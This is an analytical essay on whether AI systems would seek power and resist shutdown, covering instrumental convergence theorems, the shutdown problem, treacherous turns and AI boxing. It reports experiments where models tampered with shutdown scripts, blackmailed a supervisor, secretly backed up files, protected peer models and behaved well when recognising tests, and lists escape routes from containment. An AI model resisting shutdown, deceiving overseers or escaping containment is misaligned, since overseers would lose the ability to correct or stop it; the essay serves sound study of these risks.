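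The third value is cognitive enhancement. A cleverer agent usually makes better decisions, but intelligence takes time and hardware, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. The incentive to become cleverer is strongest for an agent that has an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since being first could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

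Better technology, the fourth value, lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on who is judging. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the hand-loom weavers whose skills they replaced had good reasons to oppose them. Even an AI without rivals might leave some technologies alone, because they would take a lot of resources to develop or could endanger its stability.

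The fifth value is resources. Bostrom argues that a single self-copying space probe could start colonising much of the observable universe, so a superintelligence could collect resources with very little effort, and even slightly useful ones would be worth having. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep gathering resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could go on acquiring equipment to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain.

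The paperclip checker behaves this way only if checking uses up nothing it cares about and no other action would serve its goals better. Bostrom also exempts agents that cannot easily acquire or use resources. Agents with competitors of similar power may be exempt too, since the competitors may already have taken everything within reach. The strongest form of his claim is therefore about a superintelligence without serious rivals, and no AI system in 2026 fits that description.

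### The counting argument

Bostrom supports the thesis with examples, but there is also a simple mathematical argument for it. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat its ranking of the ten outcomes as random. Each outcome then has a 1 in 10 chance of being its favourite. The AI will accept being switched off only if that outcome is its favourite, so the probability that it will stay on is 90 per cent. In general, if staying on leaves n outcomes open, the probability is n/(n + 1).

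The argument depends on the AI being able to choose. Suppose it scores each outcome with a random number between 0 and 1, and chance decides which of the nine outcomes it gets if it stays on. The average of nine random scores is as likely to be below the score for being switched off as above it, so the AI is equally likely to prefer either option. With most random goals, the AI prefers to stay on only because it expects to steer towards the outcome it likes best.

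Turner and colleagues developed the idea into a set of theorems. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that take an agent from one state to another and a reward for being in each. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step compared with the one before. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

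If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. For an agent that cares only about the long run, a position with nine final states to choose from has a power of 9/10, the average of the highest of nine random numbers. This matches the probability in the counting argument because the chance that a random number falls below a given value equals that value, such as 90 per cent for 0.9. The average of the highest of nine numbers is therefore also the probability that a tenth will fail to beat it.

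The theorems concern "most" reward functions in a specific sense. Suppose one action leaves open copies of all the options another action leaves open, and perhaps more. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, then, under certain conditions on the layout of the states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first action as favour the second. This guarantee is weaker than 90 per cent, but it covers far more situations.

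Agents that maximise their average reward over the long run also tend not to end up in any one particular final state, and being switched off is usually one such state. Turner and colleagues show that in the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player, avoiding immediate death is the best policy for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

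In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Alexander Turner and his colleagues conjecture but do not prove that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", which would include people. They do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others. Their results also cover only perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas real AI systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings.

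A position with more power in their sense is not always the better choice for most goals. In one of their examples, a position with a power of 3/4 gives access to three final states, and a position with a power of 2/3 leads more directly to two of the same three. The more powerful position is the better choice for only a third of random goals, because going there is a detour unless the best final state is the one that only it can reach.

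### From useful to catastrophic

The theorems are therefore some way from Bostrom's conclusion. Thorstad divides the distance into three claims of increasing strength:

- power would help to achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power;
- they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

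The case that AI is dangerous depends on the third claim, but most arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and won't give these up for a large gain. Most people pursue some money and influence, far fewer do so in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

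This comparison works well for an AI that shares some human values, but less well for Bostrom's pi calculator, which has only one goal and so has nothing to weigh against it. Applying Bostrom's argument to real systems requires showing that they could be almost as indifferent to people as the pi calculator is.

Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI's values could be wrong enough for it to treat humanity as an obstacle. It might give far too little weight to people losing control, or it might give this great weight but value something else without limit, so that enough of that thing would outweigh any harm to people. Suppose an AI counts the loss of human control as minus one billion and each star it can use as plus one. It would never harm people to gain one solar system, but the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, enough to outweigh the loss. Such an AI could behave well as long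 as it could gain only a little by harming people.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems address the wrong step. An AI's resistance to being switched off would explain why people could not easily stop it if it were trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. And Turner and colleagues define power only as the ability to achieve goals, which an AI could equally want in order to save whales or help people.

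His most inventive objection is to how the argument counts outcomes. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave. If there are nine outcomes outside Dreamland and 91 inside, a random goal has a 91 per cent chance of favouring Dreamland. By the same reasoning that made AI look dangerous, most AIs would enter Dreamland and do no harm.

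One could accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy solution. One could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and would care about them no more than about being off. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

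The reply seems right, and it undermines the counting argument as evidence about real AI. But there is a better reason to expect AI systems to resist being switched off. Developers build them to get things done in the outside world, and a system that is off, or lost in Dreamland, gets none of them done. Clark similarly argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, switching it off early makes the goal harder to achieve, whatever proportion of possible goals are like this. Clark concedes that this establishes an incentive but not its strength, so it doesn't predict behaviour. For that we need evidence such as the experiments on shutdown and blackmail in the next section.

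### Goals that come from training

Thorstad's last objection is that trained goals are not chosen at random. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who enjoys robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the share of shuffled values that favour crime without changing his chance of becoming a criminal. Similarly, if an AI is reasonably good at learning values and is trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment, it is not merely luck if it ends up preferring being switched off to harming people.

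Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. A later result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar partly answers the objection. Clark reports that they consider only the goals compatible with an AI's training, and argue that an agent which learns one of these is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. Training narrows the range of goals but doesn't determine what the agent will want in unfamiliar circumstances. Langosco's key collector, for example, had a goal that fitted the training levels perfectly but went wrong elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training leaves an AI with a goal, and that many different goals are compatible with the training. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for a language model that has learned a great deal about human values.

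In *Instrumental Divergence*, by contrast, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what follows. He first separates what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, because stopping to improve its mind or stockpile resources would only delay the milk.

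The counting example shows how much a penalty for resisting shutdown can matter. With nine outcomes available, 90 per cent of random goals are better served by staying on if resisting carries no penalty. The figure drops to 70 per cent if the penalty is 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, and to 40 per cent if it is 0.5.

One objection is that a superintelligence could acquire power so easily that the drawbacks would be negligible. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the AI's desires. This is partly right, since an AI might dislike spending any time away from its calculations. But ability reduces some drawbacks whatever the agent wants. A better planner is less likely to fail, and failure is a large part of what makes grabbing power a bad idea for most people.

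Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, an AI with random desires is equally likely to favour either, even if one action keeps the AI alive and the other destroys it. The result matches the version of the counting example in which chance picks the outcome, because in a one-off choice the AI has no later decisions to make.

Gallow finds that when agents with random desires have more than two options, or face a series of choices, they have three biases. They lean towards actions that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires, or that give them more choices later. The first bias arises because an action with many possible results tends to have a middling expected value, and a middling value is rarely the highest of several. In one of his examples, the three available actions have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen, so the bias is modest.

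The second bias confirms one of Bostrom's five values. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such. He suggests that a highly disruptive AI might leave more to chance by surviving than by ending its own life. But an agent that no longer exists has no further choices, so the third bias will often favour survival in practice. Gallow accepts that this bias and a bias towards survival may overlap in particular decisions.

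Arguments like Bostrom's assume that power or survival would "promote" an agent's goal, so they depend on an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines two accounts, one based on probability and one on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. The probability account is closer to Bostrom's own wording, which mentions "the chances of the agent's goal being realized". It suits a goal like winning an election, which an agent either achieves or doesn't, but not the goal of the pi calculator, because there is no point at which it has calculated as many digits as possible. Measuring how much of a goal an agent expects to achieve, as theories of expected utility do, avoids this difficulty but requires assuming that AI systems maximise expected utility.

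### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney makes that assumption and uses it to rescue part of the thesis. He treats an agent's situation as a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome, and measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first situation extends the range in every direction, practically every agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

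These results cover several of the instrumental values Bostrom describes. An agent that survives can usually still bring about what would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information is never a disadvantage, because an agent can ignore it. Money and computing power expand an agent's options for nearly everything it might do. These arguments are somewhat idealised, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

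Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His example has four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An easy-to-please agent, content with anything except one terrible outcome, prefers the first option, while a hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome, prefers the second.

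| Option | Chance of a good result, easy to please | Chance of a good result, hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent chooses the power to prevent, and the second chooses the power to promote. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option it will choose or which option gives it more power.

This problem disappears when power is absolute. Someone who could bring about any outcome would have both kinds of power, so for every agent that maximises expected utility, absolute power is at least as good as any alternative, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power. If AIs live in a world like ours, where nobody can hope to control everything and grabbing power is risky, the thesis may be of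 little use for predicting their behaviour.

Bostrom's fourth premise depends partly on his first. A fast takeoff could put near-absolute power within one system's reach, but if progress were slow and many systems competed, the thesis would be a much weaker guide. Tarsney adds that the exact odds hardly matter for deciding whether to worry, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be alarming. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

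### Other ways to avoid interference

Even an AI that wants to be free of interference need not want to get rid of people. Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends order a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

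Clark argues that an AI could reduce human interference by removing people, complying with their wishes, making itself indispensable, or influencing them so that they never want to stop it. In Clark's view, it would choose among these options by comparing what it would lose by each. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project is worth 100 to an AI, and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will end it. If the AI does nothing about this risk, it can expect 90. If it gives up 5 to keep people happy, and this cuts the risk to 1 per cent, it can expect 95 × 0.99, or about 94. If it attacks, it gets 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so attacking is the best choice only if its chance of winning is above about 94 per cent.

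Now suppose that victory would also give the AI enough resources to double the project's value. A successful attack would then be worth 200, so the AI would need only a 47 per cent chance of winning. Avoiding interference is therefore a rather weak reason for violence where cooperation works, but gaining resources can be a much stronger one.

Trade could give the AI a reason not to attack. If it needs people to run power stations and make computer chips, it loses their work by removing them. In the example, if victory without human help were worth only 60, an attack would never be worthwhile. This protection would weaken as machines took over the work. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.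 Bostrom therefore does not trust cooperation that lasts only as long as it serves the AI's goal.

An AI could also leave Earth and live in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that did this would give up very little by sparing the planet. Cooperation and avoidance would both be more likely if it cared about people even slightly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people abroad. A small concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare the Earth, unless it valued the extra sunlight more. If it had no such concern, even a tiny gain would be a reason to take the planet. An AI that planned to leave would also need resources from Earth to reach space, and it might worry that the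 people it left behind would build a rival.

Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, which could give it reasons to behave in ways we cannot easily predict. For example, if it thought the other superintelligence was testing it, it might treat people well to pass the test.

The weaker claim, that an AI would have a reason to reduce people's control over it, is easier to defend against these objections than the claim that it would kill them. Clark argues that it could apply even to an AI whose goal was human welfare. Such an AI would have no reason to exterminate people, but it might still see their power to overrule it as a risk to its plans. Suppose 1,000 officials can switch it off, in a world of eight billion people. If it values everyone equally, a given harm to each official counts for only one eight-millionth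 as much as the same harm to each person on Earth. It could therefore justify manipulating the officials for a very small benefit to everyone else, and people would keep their formal authority but never be able to use it. Clark's argument assumes an AI that is sure of its goal and its own competence. An AI that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them in control.

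## Whether a misbehaving system could be switched off

An AI with reasons to resist human control would be much less dangerous if people could always stop it. In the talk that Amara transcribes, Bostrom imagines someone objecting that if a computer started sticking electrodes into people's faces, "we'd just shut it off". He answers that people may depend on the system by then, and that an intelligent adversary can anticipate threats and plan around them.

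### Depending on the machine

Bostrom's example of dependence is the internet, which has no obvious off switch. Even if it had one, using it would stop payments, deliveries and access to hospital records, so hardly anyone would dare. A working switch can therefore be useless. Suppose that turning an AI off would do society 50 units of harm, and that leaving it on carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster doing 1,000 units. The expected harm from leaving it on is 20 units, so a careful government would leave it on unless it thought the chance of disaster was above 5 per cent. An AI that kept the government's estimate below that figure could avoid being switched off without tampering with the switch.

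People can foresee dependence, though, and limit it by keeping older systems working or dividing the work among several unconnected AIs. These precautions cost money, so competition will tempt businesses to skip them. Dependence also doesn't prevent people from switching off a new system that nobody uses yet, so for an AI that misbehaves in the laboratory, Bostrom has to rely on his other answer.

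### The chimpanzee comparison

Bostrom says that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on us than on them. He pretends to choke to remind his audience that humans have an off switch too. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to use it, but humans were better at planning.

Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees and Neanderthals leaves out most of the advantages that people have over AI. Chimpanzees did not build or train us, and they had no way to switch us off. AI developers choose what a system learns from, test it before release, control the computers it runs on and can return to an older version if they dislike a new one. Unlike chimpanzees, they have also had decades of warnings like Bostrom's. Neanderthals were much closer to being our equals, but nobody knows exactly why they died out.

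Bostrom's comparison shows that strength and a motive are not enough to control a cleverer species, but not that someone who starts out in control will lose it. A king and his general would be a closer match. The king chooses the general and can dismiss him, and most generals obey, but some have plotted in secret until enough of the army was on their side and then seized the throne. The power to dismiss a general helps only if the king learns of the plot in time. Bostrom therefore needs to explain how an AI that people can switch off could become one that they can't. A fast takeoff is one possibility, and concealment is another.

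### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's smile-making AI tells jokes while it is weak only because it has no better way to make people smile. A more calculating AI might realise that people would switch it off or retrain it if they knew its goal, and so behave well until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. If an AI would attack only when its chance of winning was above 94 per cent, then at 10 per cent it would cooperate just as reliably as an AI that cares about people, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

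Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous AI can tell when it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI has a dangerous goal. If a dangerous AI would misbehave in one test out of five, and a safe one never would, then 20 clean tests reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent. But if a dangerous AI would recognise every test and pass it, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests they run.

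A treacherous turn would be hard to carry out, because the AI would need a goal that extends beyond its current task, an accurate understanding of its own situation, and enough self-control never to reveal its intentions. AI systems will probably acquire these abilities gradually, so some are likely to try too early and get caught. Good behaviour is also not a reason to become more suspicious of an AI, since the estimate in the example stays at 10 per cent. The possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence, such as a model's internal activity, but it is not evidence that any particular AI is hiding something.

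### When an agent would resist

Whether an agent resists shutdown depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value if it keeps running and none if it doesn't. It faces a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, which it can prevent by giving up 1 unit. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, and preventing shutdown is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent resists. If it also values compliance at 1.5 units, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.5, and it doesn't resist.

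| What the agent values | Leave the switch alone | Prevent shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project worth 10 | 8 | 9 | Resist |
| A project worth 10, and compliance worth 1.5 | 9.5 | 9 | Comply |
| A project worth 20, and compliance worth 1.5 | 17.5 | 19 | Resist |

In the last row, the agent values compliance as much as before, but the project is worth enough to outweigh it. This happens whenever the project is worth more than 12.5.

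Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six conditions, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and reliably try to cause it if it prefers to be off. Thornley wants an agent that does neither, shuts down when someone presses the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy with a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them anyway.

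Several of the conditions amount to basic competence, such as thinking at least one step ahead and wanting better odds of getting the preferred outcome. The most important condition here is that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tampered with the button. The agent in the first row of the table meets this condition, but the agent in the second row does not, which is why it can want to keep running and still leave the button alone.

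An agent with no preference about the button would also be safe, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must therefore prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run are ties. In the other pairs, at least 30, the agent prefers one run to the other. This assumes that the agent can compare every pair, and Thornley has been exploring agents that cannot.

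The more patient an agent is, the more it would sacrifice to keep running. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to avoid being shut down before tomorrow. This makes shutdown harder to ensure, because developers need patient agents for long projects.

Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on the obvious remedy of training the agent to dislike tampering. First, the dislike might be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Second, the dislike might be too weak. It could last throughout training but fail when the agent finds an unusually valuable opportunity, as in the last row of the table. He concludes that such training can be at most part of the solution.

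### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that results like these do not support fears of human extinction without substantial further assumptions. To avoid extinction, an AI needs to shut down on request only when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. An agent may also have many goals, and staying on might serve one while conflicting with another, such as respect for people's wishes. A catastrophe would seriously set back many goals. To show that an agent would resist shutdown even when a catastrophe would follow, one must assume that it gives no weight to human welfare or that something else outweighs it.

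Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent generally wants from what it wants once it has been asked to stop. His dog picks up something disgusting because it would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to because it would rather do so than disobey. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down when asked.

A request to stop can also give an agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful to its goals. Suppose that an agent values being off at 0 and expects its project to be worth 10. When its operators urgently ask it to stop, it concludes that it has a 30 per cent chance of losing 30 instead if it carries on. Carrying on is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the agent prefers to shut down even if it does not care about tampering. But an agent that trusts its operators less, and puts the chance of a loss at 5 per cent, still values carrying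 on at 8. According to Clark, an agent unsure of its goal would prefer to defer, provided that it judges its own uncertainty well and people are reasonably rational.

This reply works best for an agent that has already received the request. A dog that expects to hear "drop it" can carry its prize out of earshot, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would hide any reason for people to make the request. Thorstad's own statement of the problem also requires that an agent not prevent such requests, and he expects an agent that cares about human preferences to meet that requirement. So the disagreement is again about how much AI systems will care about what people want.

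Thorstad is more optimistic about shutdown than Krakovna and Kramar. Their model treats all goals that fit the agent's training as equally likely, however differently those goals apply to situations the agent has never met. He compares this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal might still steal an unattended albino snake because they had never come across one. Modern AI systems learn general ideas such as theft, and he thinks they can likewise learn that they should honour requests to shut down. He admits that these systems have an imperfect record in new situations, but it is far better than the model implies.

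His last argument concerns how much performance the proposed solutions sacrifice. Thornley and others have trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, and to choose at random how long a run will be. In one maze game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while the specially trained agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 99, the ordinary agent gets 99 and the specially trained agent averages 50.

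The designers know about this loss, which arises only when an agent can influence how long it runs. Whether it is worth accepting depends partly on how strongly real AI systems resist being switched off, which researchers have been trying to measure.

### Experiments on shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, ran the most comprehensive of these tests. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. A model could avoid shutdown by tampering with the shutdown script, and it counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of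 runs.

In these runs, nobody had told the models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions made clear that this applied even in the middle of a task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

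Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda extended this work in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,000 runs for each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately issued the command that would shut it down. It did so in 7 per cent of runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when they told it in advance to comply. The figure rose to 100 per cent when they explained that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should comply by continuing to request problems, and stayed there when they added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

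The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they finished the maths. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning was about completing the task or saving its work, and often included speculation that the warning was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour pointed to accidents caused by ambiguous instructions more than to a drive to survive, although a mild preference for survival remained possible.

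A reader of the article objected in a comment that resisting shutdown to finish a task was exactly the behaviour people had feared. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, who predicted that machines would protect themselves to achieve their goals, not because they valued survival. But the experiments show that clear instructions easily outweighed this motive. In terms of the table above, compliance had a high value for the models once they were told that people wanted it. The reader doubted that such instructions would work in the long run, because nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

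BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, published a small replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 under clarified instructions. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, a million shutdowns would produce about 3,000 failures.

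Thorstad adds that the Palisade experiment involved no serious harm and used a single task, and that most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from one model. A little evidence comes from other settings. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) mentions a Palisade test from December 2025 in which a robot showed some resistance even though its instructions allowed it to be shut down. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier questionnaires in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference to avoid shutdown. It also cautions that a model that chooses to keep running in a test may not have self-preservation as an objective.

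### Blackmail, and what happened in newer models

A 2025 experiment tested whether models would hurt someone to avoid being replaced. As Thorstad describes it, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

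Some of the models' reasoning closely matched Bostrom's argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model whose goal was to serve American interests. It argued that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It recognised that using the affair could count as blackmail, but decided that the stakes justified it.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trace the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations in which it could not send emails or use other tools. They think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

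They then looked for training that would prevent such behaviour. Across three tests, including the blackmail one, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of temptation scenarios 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

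According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports perfect scores on these tests for its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. But a perfect score can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent.

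Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, which is one ingredient of a treacherous turn, so developers cannot take a score of zero at face value. The model still refrained from blackmail in about 93 per cent of runs, and the result does not show that it had a hidden goal or was waiting for an opportunity.

Lynch and colleagues also ran new simulations with models released in 2026. In one run, a Gemini model told to accept shutdown gracefully secretly backed up its own files. The researchers were looking for failures, so such cases show what is possible but not how often it would happen in normal use.

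Models sometimes protect one another as well. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes findings that models have inflated other models' scores, tampered with shutdown mechanisms and copied another model's files to save it from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and a supervisor that protects another system might not report misbehaviour that would lead people to switch that system off.

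## Whether a closed system could hold a superintelligence

If people cannot count on switching off a misbehaving AI, they could try to keep it away from anything it might damage. Bostrom calls this putting the AI in a box. In the talk that Amara transcribes, he describes the box as a secure software environment, such as a virtual reality simulation, and accepts that it might make our job "a little bit easier". He then lists several ways it could fail and concludes that a superintelligence has to be safe even after it escapes.

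### What a closed system has to get right

Bostrom's examples imply four requirements:

- The software must have no flaw that the AI could exploit, and a superintelligence would be better than human hackers at finding one.
- The people around the system must not help the AI, knowingly or otherwise. Even on a disconnected computer, it might deceive an employee, or fake a fault and manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it.
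- The hardware must not affect the outside world in any way that its designers overlooked, for instance by giving off radio signals.
- The AI's answers must be safe to act on. A blueprint for a useful technology could have a hidden side effect that the AI had planned.

Engineers can test software for known kinds of fault but not for a physical effect that nobody has thought of, such as the one an evolutionary algorithm used when it turned a circuit board into a makeshift radio.

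Some of these barriers are layered, so an AI that found a bug in its software would still be on a disconnected computer. If it had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past each of two barriers, it would have a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. But the chances are probably not independent, since an AI clever enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the other. The barriers do not stop harmful advice, because people take it out of the closed system themselves.

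The designers of a closed system have to block every escape route, while the AI needs only one. The same is true of bank vaults, which thieves rarely empty, so Bostrom's argument relies on the AI being far better at finding routes than its keepers are at closing them. Even then, the AI could not escape if no route existed, just as the best chess player in the world will lose with a lone king against any competent opponent who has a king and queen. People could put an AI in that position by sealing it in, letting nothing out and never looking at what it had done, but then there would be no point in building it.

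### Why a useful AI has influence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes containment as a balance between security and usability, in which the most secure arrangement could make the AI useless. An oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, is meant to keep most of the benefit while removing most of the danger. But people ask questions in order to act on the answers, so a useful oracle will still affect what happens.

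Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let the AI answer only yes or no. This would make it harder for the AI to persuade people, but its answers would still give it some influence over what happens. One answer lets it choose between two outcomes, and 20 answers let it choose among about a million.

How much harm an oracle's answer can do depends on the question. Suppose doctors have two approved drugs for a disease, one that saves 60 patients in 100 and one that saves 50, and they ask the oracle which is better. A lie would lead to at most 10 more deaths per 100 patients. If they asked it to invent a new drug instead, the right answer might save nearly everybody, but the wrong one might do harm that took decades to appear. People can limit the damage by asking only questions to which any answer would be tolerable, but this also limits what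 they can gain.

The trade-off is much less severe when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people could safely accept a theorem even if a hostile oracle had written the proof. Few of the most important questions are this easy to check; nobody can be sure, for example, what an economic policy will do without trying it.

An honest oracle would have influence too. If it forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true. Accuracy alone would give the oracle no reason to choose one forecast over the other, but an oracle with another goal could choose the forecast that served that goal.

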